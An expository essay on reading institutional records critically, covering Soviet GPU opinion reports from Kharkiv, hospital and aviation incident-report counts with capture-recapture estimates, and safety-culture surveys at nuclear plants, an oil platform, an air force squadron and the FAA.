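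The GPU was reporting on the popularity of arrests it had carried out. It could gain from showing both that workers approved and that enough opposition remained to need more police work. The compiler used two headings, "positive reactions" and "negative reactions", with eight entries under one and ten under the other. Neither covered workers who did not care. The tsarist censors had put two-thirds of their letters in that category, so the Kharkiv form may have left out the most common reaction. The report is dated January, but several entries describe events of 1 and 2 February, so the compiler must have finished it later than the date suggests.

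All the information comes from one police office, so a reader cannot compare rival reporters, but can compare what workers did at public meetings with what they said afterwards. At the Red Thread factory on 31 January, workers at a union meeting applauded a proposal to dismiss three oppositionists and suggested a fourth. The next day a worker named Maslovich told colleagues that he deeply regretted speaking at the meeting. He said that he had not known about the campaign, that his Russian was poor, and that he was really against the opposition. The compiler filed this retraction under positive reactions. The GPU's account of the meeting does not mention Maslovich's speech, but he had evidently said something that now frightened him, so applause was not the workers' only response.

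The two headings are the compiler's interpretation, and they are unreliable. The positive reactions include one from Takhtaulov, a typist at a printing house, who said that the opposition defended the workers and that people had always been arrested for telling the truth. The negative ones include one from a man who called the oppositionists careerists who would betray the workers at any moment. The compiler apparently filed whole conversations under a single heading, so a count of entries would not measure support. He also noted that Takhtaulov liked to drink, and that a worker named Danilovich was "spreading rumours" that the GPU beat its prisoners. If the reader sets aside the word "rumours", the police report records an allegation against the police, with no sign that anyone looked into it.

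Some of the critical remarks are hard to explain as invention. Workers at a tile factory asked how they could vote for a ruthless struggle against people they had never heard speak. Another man pointed out that Communists in capitalist countries had seats in parliament and their own newspapers. A policeman inventing a conspiracy to please Stalin would more likely have added a link to a foreign enemy. The only such link in the report comes from a worker who attacked the opposition, saying it had the help of the foreign bourgeoisie. Two metalworkers agreed, in crudely antisemitic language, that everyone would have followed Trotsky if he had not been a Jew. Their remark fitted neither the loyal worker nor the Trotskyist plotter of official propaganda, which makes it more believable.

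Repeated claims within a report are weaker evidence than they seem. Workers in three places mentioned 150 oppositionists in Moscow, who were described either as arrested or as members of a secret organisation. The workers were probably repeating the same news, because one of them also complained that the newspaper had printed only ten names. A deputy prosecutor told a factory meeting that there had been about 200 arrests.

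A historian could look for those ten names in the newspapers of January 1929, and for the arrested workers in union minutes and court files. Rimmel's Leningrad reports, from five or six years later, contain admiration for Trotsky and antisemitic remarks about the leadership. They make the Kharkiv conversations more plausible, although officials with similar habits wrote both sets of reports.

Food hardly comes up in the Kharkiv report, and only one worker mentions wages. Rimmel found that people in Leningrad kept bringing political discussions back to food prices. The gap in the Kharkiv report probably reflects what the GPU asked its informers to listen for. The approving remarks repeat the official phrase "counter-revolutionary activities" so often that they reveal little about what the speakers believed. Frans, a factory employee, gave one reason for caution when he said that anyone who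 spoke against anything would be classed as an oppositionist and arrested.

After these corrections, a historian can be fairly confident that some Kharkiv workers openly doubted the arrests, that their reasons varied, and that others were afraid to say what they thought. The report cannot show what share of the workforce any of these groups made up.

### What the reports reveal about their compilers

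The same pages are much better evidence about the GPU. The compiler recorded names, workplaces and party membership, which were useful for following people up, but did not count how many workers held each view. He treated a question about press freedom as a security matter. He accepted a frightened man's apology as a positive reaction, so a public show of agreement was apparently enough for him.

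This imbalance is common in such records because the compiler's choices affect every line, while a worker may appear only once, through an informer's memory. A historian with several hundred svodki has that many direct examples of how officials sorted and labelled people, but only second-hand accounts of what those people said.

The compilers' culture can still be hard to infer. Officials who used the required phrases may not have believed them, so a standard form is often better evidence about the head office that designed it than about the local staff who filled it in. The most important decisions may also have left no record. Graziosi notes that from 1922 or 1923 seven Soviet leaders met privately, without Trotsky, before the official sessions of the Politburo, the party's top committee. A historian with only the official papers would learn how the leaders conducted formal meetings but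 miss the private ones where they settled things.

Historians can also sometimes see the people in a report more clearly than the official who wrote it intended. For about three weeks after Kirov's murder, the government did not reveal that the killer, Nikolaev, had belonged to the Communist Party. Leningraders kept saying that he had, and party officials reported this as an unhealthy rumour and asked their superiors to help refute it. A physics teacher wondered aloud to a colleague whether Nikolaev might have been an honest member who had lost faith in the party's policies. She was right about his membership, but officials preserved her remark because they thought it was wrong.

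## What a count of incident reports can and cannot show

Police summaries of Soviet opinion could not show how many people held each view, because the compilers had not counted them. In hospitals, airlines and factories, by contrast, staff file incident reports when something goes wrong or nearly does, and managers count the reports by month and department. These totals depend on what people noticed and chose to write down just as much as an informer's account of a conversation does, although they look more objective.

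Three quantities multiply to give the total:

reports = incidents × chance that someone notices an incident × chance that someone reports it once noticed

Multiplying the two chances gives the reporting rate, the share of incidents that someone reported. The same identity applies to near misses at an airport and to the incident log of an AI company. An invented example with two hospital units shows how a count of reports can mislead.

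| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that someone notices | 40% | 75% |
| Chance of a report once noticed | 50% | 80% |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |

Unit A has twice as many incidents, but a manager who ranked the units by number of reports would think it was safer. Its 20 reports could have come from 25 incidents at a reporting rate of 80%, or from 400 at a rate of 5%. Another year of data would not show which. If unit A filed 40 reports the next year, it might have had twice as many incidents, or its staff might have started checking more carefully or stopped fearing blame.

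### Better-led teams with more recorded errors

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson encountered this problem when she studied drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors and found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson meanwhile sent a questionnaire to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74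 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated).

Good managers might have caused errors, or their staff might have been more willing to reveal them. To find out which, a second researcher observed and interviewed people in each unit without knowing the error rates or the survey results. He ranked the eight units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the order closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Nurses in the two units with the most recorded errors described mistakes as natural and normal to document, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

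Two other results fit the explanation that managers mainly affected what staff were willing to report. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how staff rated their units. If the well-led units had had sicker patients or given more drugs, they should have had more of these reactions too. The manager's coaching also had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in chart review, though eight units are too few to rule out chance.

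Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors were inextricably mixed in her data, and that researchers can seldom separate them in a working organisation. She did not claim that the open units were safer. Openness may have helped staff notice errors as well as report them, since the better-rated units caught more errors before they reached a patient. The study therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from noticing and how much from reporting.

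Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences arose in small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and that groups within the same hospital differed. A hospital's total can therefore combine reports from wards where staff feel free to report incidents and wards where they are afraid to.

### Comparing reports with patients' charts

Researchers can estimate how much a reporting system misses by looking for the same incidents in another source. In hospitals they usually review charts. Nurses screen a sample of patients' records for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then judge whether something went wrong.

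In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (2007), Sari, Sheldon and colleagues compared staff incident reports with a review of patient charts for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. The chart reviewers found 303 incidents and staff had reported 54. Since 33 incidents appeared in both sources, there were 324 different incidents in all. Staff had reported only six of the 136 that harmed a patient. The hospital filed a high number of reports to the national system, so it was not especially secretive.

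Staff at Dutch hospitals reported even less of the harm recorded in patients' charts. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 patient records from 14 hospitals with staff reports, patients' complaints and legal claims. The records contained 498 adverse events, or injuries caused by care rather than illness. Staff had reported 10, and patients' complaints and claims brought the total to 18.

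Staff in these hospitals had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned an adverse event that the reviewers had found. Staff often reported departures from procedure, while the reviewers looked for injuries. A hospital can therefore have many incident reports that cover very little of the harm it does to patients.

People may also see an injury without regarding it as an incident. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) followed up cases of harm it had already identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals answered questions about 266 cases, had failed to record 49% of them, and gave unclear answers about another 16%. Often they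 had defined harm too narrowly. OR Manager (2025) adds that in 20% of cases staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness. A low reporting rate is weak evidence that staff are afraid to report until an investigator has ruled out confusion about what counts as an incident.

In a 2012 report, the same office found that hospitals captured only 14% of such events. The apparent improvement proves little, because the newer figure includes events that hospitals found by any method, most commonly through their own reviews of records.

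Hospitals also leave out some recorded events when they have to report to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events hospitals had recorded, they were required to report 15 to the government and reported five of those.

### Comparing one hospital with another

England's National Health Service has collected incident reports from hospitals since 2003, and regulators have used the numbers to judge which hospitals are safe. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether this is justified. In 2011 the median hospital trust, a body that runs one or more hospitals, filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. A trust's reporting rate had almost no correlation (-0.01) with its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

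Death rates are a poor measure of safety, because most patients who die in hospital would have died even with good care. Report counts may therefore still contain some information about safety, but the result gives regulators no reason to rank hospitals by them.

The counts were slightly more closely related to how staff felt about reporting. Trusts filed more reports where more staff said in a national survey that their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and treated reports confidentially (0.17). They filed fewer where more staff said their employer punished people involved in incidents (-0.18). The count was significantly related to whether staff had reported an incident, but not to whether they had recently seen one. Even the largest of these correlations explains only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings, and the questionnaires have their own distortions.

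Howell and colleagues also conclude that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims. Their tables do not support this, since none of the links between claims and overall reporting is statistically significant.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) had already found in the system's early data that hospitals with more reports had better staff-survey results on safety culture, but no better or worse death rates. A high count is therefore modest evidence of openness and almost no evidence about how often things go wrong.

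### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

A chart review misses incidents too, so treating it as complete overstates the reporting rate. The capture-recapture method uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. The Danish biologist Petersen developed it in the 1890s to count plaice, and statisticians now apply it to injuries and diseases.

Suppose staff report 30 incidents on a ward, chart reviewers find 40, and 20 incidents are in both lists. The reviewers have found 20 of the 30 reported incidents, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the incidents on the ward, their 40 must be two-thirds of the total:

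incidents = reported × found in charts ÷ found in both = 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60

Staff therefore reported 30 of an estimated 60 incidents, a reporting rate of 50%. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so an estimated ten were on neither list.

The formula gives a total of about 496 incidents (54 × 303 ÷ 33) for the English hospital that Sari and colleagues studied. By that estimate, its staff reported about 11% of all incidents, compared with 17% of those that appeared in at least one source.

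Both lists must cover the same place and period and use the same definition of an incident, and whoever compares them must identify every incident they share. If that person missed five of the ward's 20 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. The lists must also be independent, so that an incident's presence in one does not make it more or less likely to be in the other. This assumption causes the most trouble, because without it the number of incidents missing from both lists could be almost anything.

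| Relationship between the two lists | Incidents on neither list | True total | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to contain different incidents | 0 | 50 | 60% |
| They are independent | 10 | 60 | 50% |
| They tend to contain the same incidents | 40 | 90 | 33% |

Reports and charts will tend to contain the same incidents if both depend on a nurse noticing that something is wrong. The method then underestimates the total and makes the reporting rate look too high. If staff instead treat a note in the chart as a substitute for a report, the method overestimates the total and makes the reporting rate look too low. The overestimate is limited, because the ward had at least the 50 incidents already found, but there is no limit to how far the method can underestimate the total.

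In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) estimated injuries at work in six US states by comparing workers' compensation claims with a government survey of employers. They expected the two sources to overlap more than independent sources would, because the same person in a company may handle both, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely appear in either.

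Assuming that the sources were independent, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the compensation system had recorded 93% of serious injuries in Washington State and 67% in New Mexico. When they instead assumed that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system were five times higher if the employer had also reported it in the survey, the estimates fell to 84% and 45%. Boden later varied several assumptions in an analysis of Californian data, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, and found that this one had the greatest effect.

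An investigator cannot tell from two lists alone how dependent they are on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. If only two are available and both probably miss incidents for the same reason, the investigator should treat the calculated reporting rate as a maximum.

### Events that are hard to hide

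Another approach starts with events that no organisation could easily conceal, such as deaths, and checks how many of them a reporting system contains. In Norway, employers must notify the labour inspectorate when an accident at work kills an employee. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compared the inspectorate's register for 2000 to 2003 with three others, covering causes of death, public compensation and private insurance claims.

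The inspectorate had registered 171 deaths and the causes-of-death register 141, with 98 in both. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 246 (171 × 141 ÷ 98), exactly the number of different deaths in all four registers combined. The exact match is partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register gives 265, and some deaths may be missing from all four. But the inspectorate had clearly missed at least 30% of fatal accidents. Many of the missing deaths were in road traffic, health and social services or the military. These deaths were known, but had not been reported to the inspectorate as accidents at work.

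The mixture of serious and minor reports can also indicate how fully staff report minor events. Suppose two similar factories each report two serious injuries in a year, but one reports 100 near misses and the other five. If neither can hide a serious injury, the first probably reports a larger share of its near misses. This argument fails if the factories do different work, or if staff also conceal serious events.

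Hospital staff evidently can leave serious events out of their reports. In the English hospital that Sari and colleagues studied, staff reported about 26% of the known incidents that did no harm but only 4% of those that did harm. The Dutch researchers found no significant difference in severity between reported and unreported events, but with only 18 reported events they could have missed a real difference. An analyst should therefore use the ratio only if a separate source, such as a death register, confirms the serious events.

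The mixture can change over time, as it did at a large Japanese hospital. Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, analysed 96,332 reports that the hospital's staff filed between 2004 and 2020. The hospital had introduced annual safety training, a monthly newspaper that encouraged reports, and a policy of not blaming people who reported incidents. Reports of near misses and incidents without harm increased first. Reports of moderate harm rose significantly only in the last period, from about 2015, while reports of severe harm and death did not change significantly.

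Koike and colleagues infer that staff first got into the habit of reporting and later overcame their fear of admitting harm. The order of events fits this explanation, and the number of severe cases stayed steady, so there is no sign that the hospital was becoming more dangerous. But severe cases were so rare that a moderate change could have gone unnoticed, and there was no independent count of incidents. The hospital also encouraged staff in different professions to report the same incident, so some of the increase in reports may be duplicates. The researchers placed the boundaries between periods at points where the number of reports had risen, which makes differences between the periods look more convincing than they are.

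### When a reporting rule changes

If an organisation changes its reporting rules on a known date while its work stays the same, a sudden jump in reports probably comes from the rule change. English hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, the national system's first years, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Some of that growth came from hospitals joining the system, but Hutchinson and colleagues measured each hospital from the date it joined and still found a steady rise over 18 months. Hospitals are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous so quickly.

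A rule can also affect a record it wasn't meant to govern. Boden and Ozonoff cite earlier work by Boden and Ruser on state laws that made compensation claims harder to file. These laws reduced the number of injuries employers reported in the separate government survey by 10%, perhaps because some employers wrongly assumed that an injury without a valid claim did not count.

When a law makes compensation harder to get, reported injuries may fall because workers take more care or because they report fewer of their injuries. If reported sprains fall immediately after the change while deaths and hospital admissions stay level, under-reporting is the more likely explanation, though a few deaths a year may be too few to be sure.

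### What immunity does to the data

Aviation has tried to raise its reporting rate by protecting the people who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had descended too early after an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

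The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. Its analysts can telephone a reporter for more details, and they remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database. The FAA will normally not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

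This protection gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they would otherwise keep to themselves. Immunity is most valuable to pilots who expect to be caught, so it also affects which mistakes they report. Suppose pilots accidentally fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times in a year and controllers notice 300 of these errors. If pilots report 80% of the errors that controllers noticed and 20% of the rest, they will file 380 reports. If better radar then lets controllers notice 600 errors and pilots report at the same rates, they will file 560 reports, 47% more, although they have made no more mistakes.

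Reporters also have a reason to describe a deliberate shortcut as an accident, since only accidental breaches qualify. The database is therefore a good source on how mistakes happen, but it is poor evidence of how often they do. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is.

Protecting reporters also makes the data harder to check. Capture-recapture depends on recognising the same event in two lists, which is difficult once the names and dates are gone. Some Dutch hospitals could not take part in Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues' study because their reporting systems were anonymous. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by letting a trusted outsider match the records before the names are removed.

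### Why targets spoil the count

Managers who learn that open units file more reports may want to set a target for the number filed. Suppose that open units in a hospital usually file 30 reports a month and fearful ones file ten, and the head of the hospital then requires every unit to file 30. A fearful unit can comply by adding 20 reports of trivial problems, such as missing pens and late lunches, without mentioning any drug errors. The count then no longer distinguishes the two kinds of unit, as happened with Soviet factories' production reports.

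A target for fewer incidents biases the count downwards, because hiding an injury is easier than preventing one. Boden and Ozonoff mention that employers may fear a high injury rate will bring an inspection. ISHN's *Can ER data help assess occupational injury underreporting?* notes concerns that companies under-report injuries to keep compensation costs low.

Publicly treating report counts as a sign of good culture can make them a worse measure of it, even if nobody sets a formal target. In 2009 England's National Patient Safety Agency publicly linked high and consistent reporting with a stronger safety culture and began publishing each hospital's figures. The link had some support in the data, but publicising it gave hospitals a reason to file more reports whether or not their staff felt safer speaking up. Counts from before the announcement are therefore better evidence of culture than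 counts from after it.

A measure based on incidents that outsiders select is harder to inflate than a count of reports. On the ward with 30 reports, staff had reported 20 of the 40 incidents that chart reviewers found. If they add 30 trivial reports to please a manager, the count doubles but the share stays at 20 of 40. To raise that share honestly, they must report the kind of incident that reviewers are likely to find. They could also raise it by leaving unreported incidents out of the charts, which would be worse for patients than the under-reporting the target was meant to fix.

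## What staff surveys and self-assessments measure

A manager cannot tell from a count of incident reports whether a department that reports few incidents is careful or afraid to report them. One remedy is to ask the staff, which many nuclear, aviation and oil companies do with a questionnaire. Some then quote the average answer as the state of their safety culture. However, the answers record only safety climate. Inferring culture from them means assuming that staff know the answers, give them honestly and broadly agree with one another.

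### From questions to a score

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed a survey of staff at 63 American nuclear power sites, 97% of the total. They worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry monitors itself. The survey had 110 statements, which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) or marked "do not know". The researchers dropped 50 that many people had left blank, that had little connection with the rest, or that repeated others. The remaining 60 fell into nine groups, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and quality of training.

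The wording of a statement affects how useful the answers are. Staff gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their own responsibility for safety, and 5.07 to statements about management's commitment. People tend to rate themselves generously, and the scores for personal responsibility were unrelated to most measures of how well a plant ran. The published sample statements are also all favourable to the plant, so an employee who agrees with everything raises its score.

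Employees also need to know which kind of safety they are rating. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, although the site had a very low rate of personal injuries. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) uses this case to argue that a company can be strict about helmets and handrails while neglecting the risk of explosions. Workers who think of helmets when they answer may give such a company a high score.

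At each nuclear site, the survey's organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people and asked senior managers to encourage them to take part. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% replied. If 80% of those who replied had answered a question favourably, they would have been only 38% of the people invited. The share of all those invited who held a favourable view could have been anywhere from 38% to 90%, depending on what the people who didn't reply thought.

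A low response rate may mean that staff were busy, but it can also reflect distrust. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide to safety culture for the offshore oil industry, warns that not everyone believes an "anonymous" survey is anonymous. In the nuclear survey, respondents gave their plant and work group. Only 3% of them worked in chemistry, which is one or two people at a typical site, so a colleague who saw the raw answers could have guessed who gave them.

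Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a good score. Morrow and colleagues found an average of 5.61 out of 7 but say no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Wright and colleagues reproduce three scales that turn percentages into grades. A score of 83% gets the top grade on one and "average" on the other two.

### Whether the staff agree

Culture is by definition shared, so an average score describes a culture only if people's answers are fairly close. In an invented example, 100 people at each of two plants rate the statement "Managers put safety before the schedule" on the seven-point scale.

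| | Plant X | Plant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 25 people answer 4, 50 answer 5 and 25 answer 6 | 75 office staff answer 6 and 25 maintenance workers answer 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 3 |
| Agreement index | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Both plants would report that their staff "somewhat agree", even though nobody at plant Y gave that answer. The people there who handle the equipment think managers put the schedule first.

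The agreement index in the last row, usually written r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the spread of the answers with the spread that would result if people answered at random:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

Random answers on a seven-point scale have a variance of 4, so plant Y's index is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7 before they treat an average as a shared view. Everyone within each of plant Y's two groups agrees, so it would be more accurate to say that the plant has two safety climates.

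Researchers who compare many organisations often use two other statistics. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between organisations. ICC(2) estimates how reliable each organisation's average is, and it rises with the number of people who answer. Morrow and colleagues report an ICC(2) above 0.70, the usual minimum, for the overall score and four of the nine groups of statements. However, their published figures imply an ICC(1) of only about 0.06, which means that about 94% of the variation was between people at the same site.

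The plant averages could still be fairly stable, because averaging about 46 people cancels out much of the difference between individuals. That stability justifies comparing one plant's average with another's, but it does not show that the staff within any plant agreed, and Morrow and colleagues do not report the agreement index for each site. The averages were less reliable on some important subjects, such as willingness to raise concerns, for which the published figures imply an ICC(2) of only about 0.5.

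### How nuclear plants assess themselves

A questionnaire is usually one part of a wider self-assessment. The operating company is expected to examine its own plant, and the NRC lists both self-assessments and independent assessments among the components of safety culture. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* gives the industry a common set of headings, with cross-references to the lists that the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency use.

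*Beyond Compliance* describes methods that a self-assessment can combine. Staff from different parts of the company discuss their own culture in workshops, where a trained facilitator helps them question what they take for granted. Assessors interview people, watch them work, and read incident reports, maintenance backlogs and managers' notes from site visits. Some companies bring in consultants or people from similar organisations. Even then, the National Academies want the company to stay in charge, because its managers will have to make any changes and staff may otherwise conclude that management has handed the problem to someone else.

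INPO and the NRC hold other data that can be used to check a plant's opinion of itself. INPO tracks human errors, injuries and lost production at every plant. NRC inspectors look for breaches of rules and procedures, and can record a wider cause. For example, if a maintenance worker has no approved work order, an inspector may attribute this to poor control of work across the plant. Four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months can lead to a formal concern if the NRC doubts that the plant is dealing with the cause. Workers can also complain directly to the NRC, which calls these complaints allegations. In 2010, sites had between one and 66 allegations each, with an average of six.

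The regulator's power over culture itself is less clear. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, Lochbaum (2014) complains that the NRC's 2011 policy statement encourages a positive safety culture without requiring one. In *Chillin' at the NRC*, he acknowledges that the agency did make the owners of several troubled plants, including Davis-Besse and Millstone, correct weaknesses in their safety cultures. But he accuses it of ignoring similar results from its own staff, 39% of whom did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command.

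### Favourable surveys before two accidents

Researchers surveyed safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform operated by Statoil, in 2003 and got favourable results. On 28 November 2004 the crew lost control of a well. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Most of the staff left by helicopter, and the about 35 who stayed eventually stopped the flow by pumping drilling mud into the well.

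Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that they contradicted it. Statoil's own inquiry blamed inadequate planning, a poor appreciation of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. A longer analysis, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes. (Statoil later changed its name to Equinor.)

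The investigations are a biased standard, because investigators know that something went wrong and are looking for failings. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a paper on the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that blaming "poor culture" may end the search for causes too early. Rule-breaking is also an ambiguous sign, since the crew who saved Snorre Alpha broke several safety regulations to do it. The culture could also have changed in the more than ten months between the survey and the blowout.

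The gap between survey and accident was much shorter at a Royal Netherlands Air Force helicopter squadron. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022, *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*) surveyed the squadron in September 2013, and 31 of its 76 members replied. That October, one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing.

The squadron's members read 28 sets of five descriptions and picked the one in each set that best fitted their workplace, rather than rating statements. The five descriptions matched five stages of maturity, from "pathological" to "generative", but appeared in random order without labels. The researchers took the most common choice as the squadron's culture.

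By this measure the squadron looked mature. For example, 87% of respondents chose the description in which every employee has the authority to judge whether something is safe and act accordingly. The accident investigators reported that the crew used non-standard radio calls, turned without clearance from the loadmaster and let an irritated ground marshaller distract them. The co-pilot saw the post but did not mention it because it seemed far enough away. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value and even predicted the reverse of what happened, since the accident arose from qualities the squadron had rated highly.

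The second part of that conclusion goes too far. The researchers themselves matched the investigators' findings to topics in the survey, and some of the matches are debatable. For instance, they classed a crew's distraction as "pathological" and the same crew's packing of a proper lunch as "generative". The survey also contained warnings. The most common answer about what follows a safety report was that nothing changes, and the investigators noted that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. Nearly a third of respondents chose a description in which managers go back on their word about the rules when there is an operational advantage.

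One accident cannot show whether a survey predicts accidents. Suppose a survey correctly identifies 80 squadrons with a good culture and 20 with a poor one, and that each year 5% of the good squadrons and 10% of the poor ones have an accident. About four good squadrons and two poor ones would have an accident each year, so two-thirds of the accidents would follow a favourable survey, even though the poor squadrons are twice as likely to have one. To test the survey, researchers need data from many organisations, including those that had no accidents.

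### Survey scores and later performance

Morrow and colleagues compared the average survey score at each of 63 sites with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and again in 2011. A higher number meant worse performance on every measure, so the correlations should be negative if the survey is useful. The table lists six of the measures.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
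| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Injury rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 21 were negative and 13 were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The cause is harder to identify. Staff answered between June and August, so the 2010 figures include events that had already happened by then. People who had recently been through an emergency shutdown may have rated their plant lower because of it.

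The 2011 figures are a better test because the survey came first. But Morrow and colleagues did not adjust them for performance in 2010. If some plants ran badly in both years, the survey scores could correlate with problems in 2011 without adding anything to what the plants' records already showed.

The researchers also report that the nine groups of statements together explained 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. These figures are too high, because with only 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15% on average. The standard correction for this lowers the range to between 10% and 43%. The highest figure is for allegations, and one site with 66 allegations could have strongly influenced it.

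The scores' correlation of −0.27 with the following year's shutdowns makes them a weak guide to any single plant. If performance followed a bell curve, about 59% of sites with below-average scores would later perform below average, compared with 41% of those with above-average scores. A below-average score would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, raising an outsider's estimate that a plant will perform poorly from 50% to 59%.

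Studies of injuries in other industries have found links of similar strength. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Better climate went with fewer accidents or injuries, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 in size. In Clarke's meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.22 across 25 studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 across six that measured accidents after the survey. The second result is evidence that bad scores are not just a reaction to bad experiences, though it rests on only six studies. Correlations with how safely employees said they behaved were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but the same people had often rated both the climate and their own behaviour.

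Studies over time have had mixed results. Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that safety climate affected how safely people behaved, and that behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate did not predict those accidents directly. Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore installations and found correlations in the expected direction, but none were significant. Injury figures also depend on reporting rates, so the real link may be stronger than it looks if workplaces with a good climate report more of their injuries.

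### The Federal Aviation Administration's survey

In early 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held focus groups to follow up on its 2019 survey of aviation safety staff, which leaked to the press. According to press accounts relayed by the National Academies, employees described an unwritten code of being "liberal-minded" about risks. They said that companies would complain to senior managers or Congress about any official who got in their way. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA had only toy weapons.

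Only about a quarter of the office's staff responded to the survey. Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that safety decisions rest on data regardless of outside pressure, which is slightly under one in eight of the whole workforce. The share of all staff who disagreed may have been lower than among respondents if angry employees were keener to answer, or higher if frightened ones stayed silent.

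After Reuters and the Washington Post reported the leaked excerpts on 7 August 2020, Congress required the FAA to survey the office's safety culture every year. The FAA hired a contractor to design the new survey, planned further focus groups, and intended to complete the first round by September 2022. It also set up a confidential reporting system for the office's staff, which had received about 400 reports by January 2022.

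The National Academies' committee approved of these steps. It also advised the FAA to ask staff how managers handle conflicts between safety and other goals, discuss the results with them, and use methods beyond surveys and focus groups. It said senior managers had to support the work visibly, or staff might see it as a formality to satisfy Congress. The committee also noted that FAA officials had emphasised leadership, communication and work processes less than reporting and learning from mistakes. This was a serious gap because many of the leaked complaints concerned senior managers.

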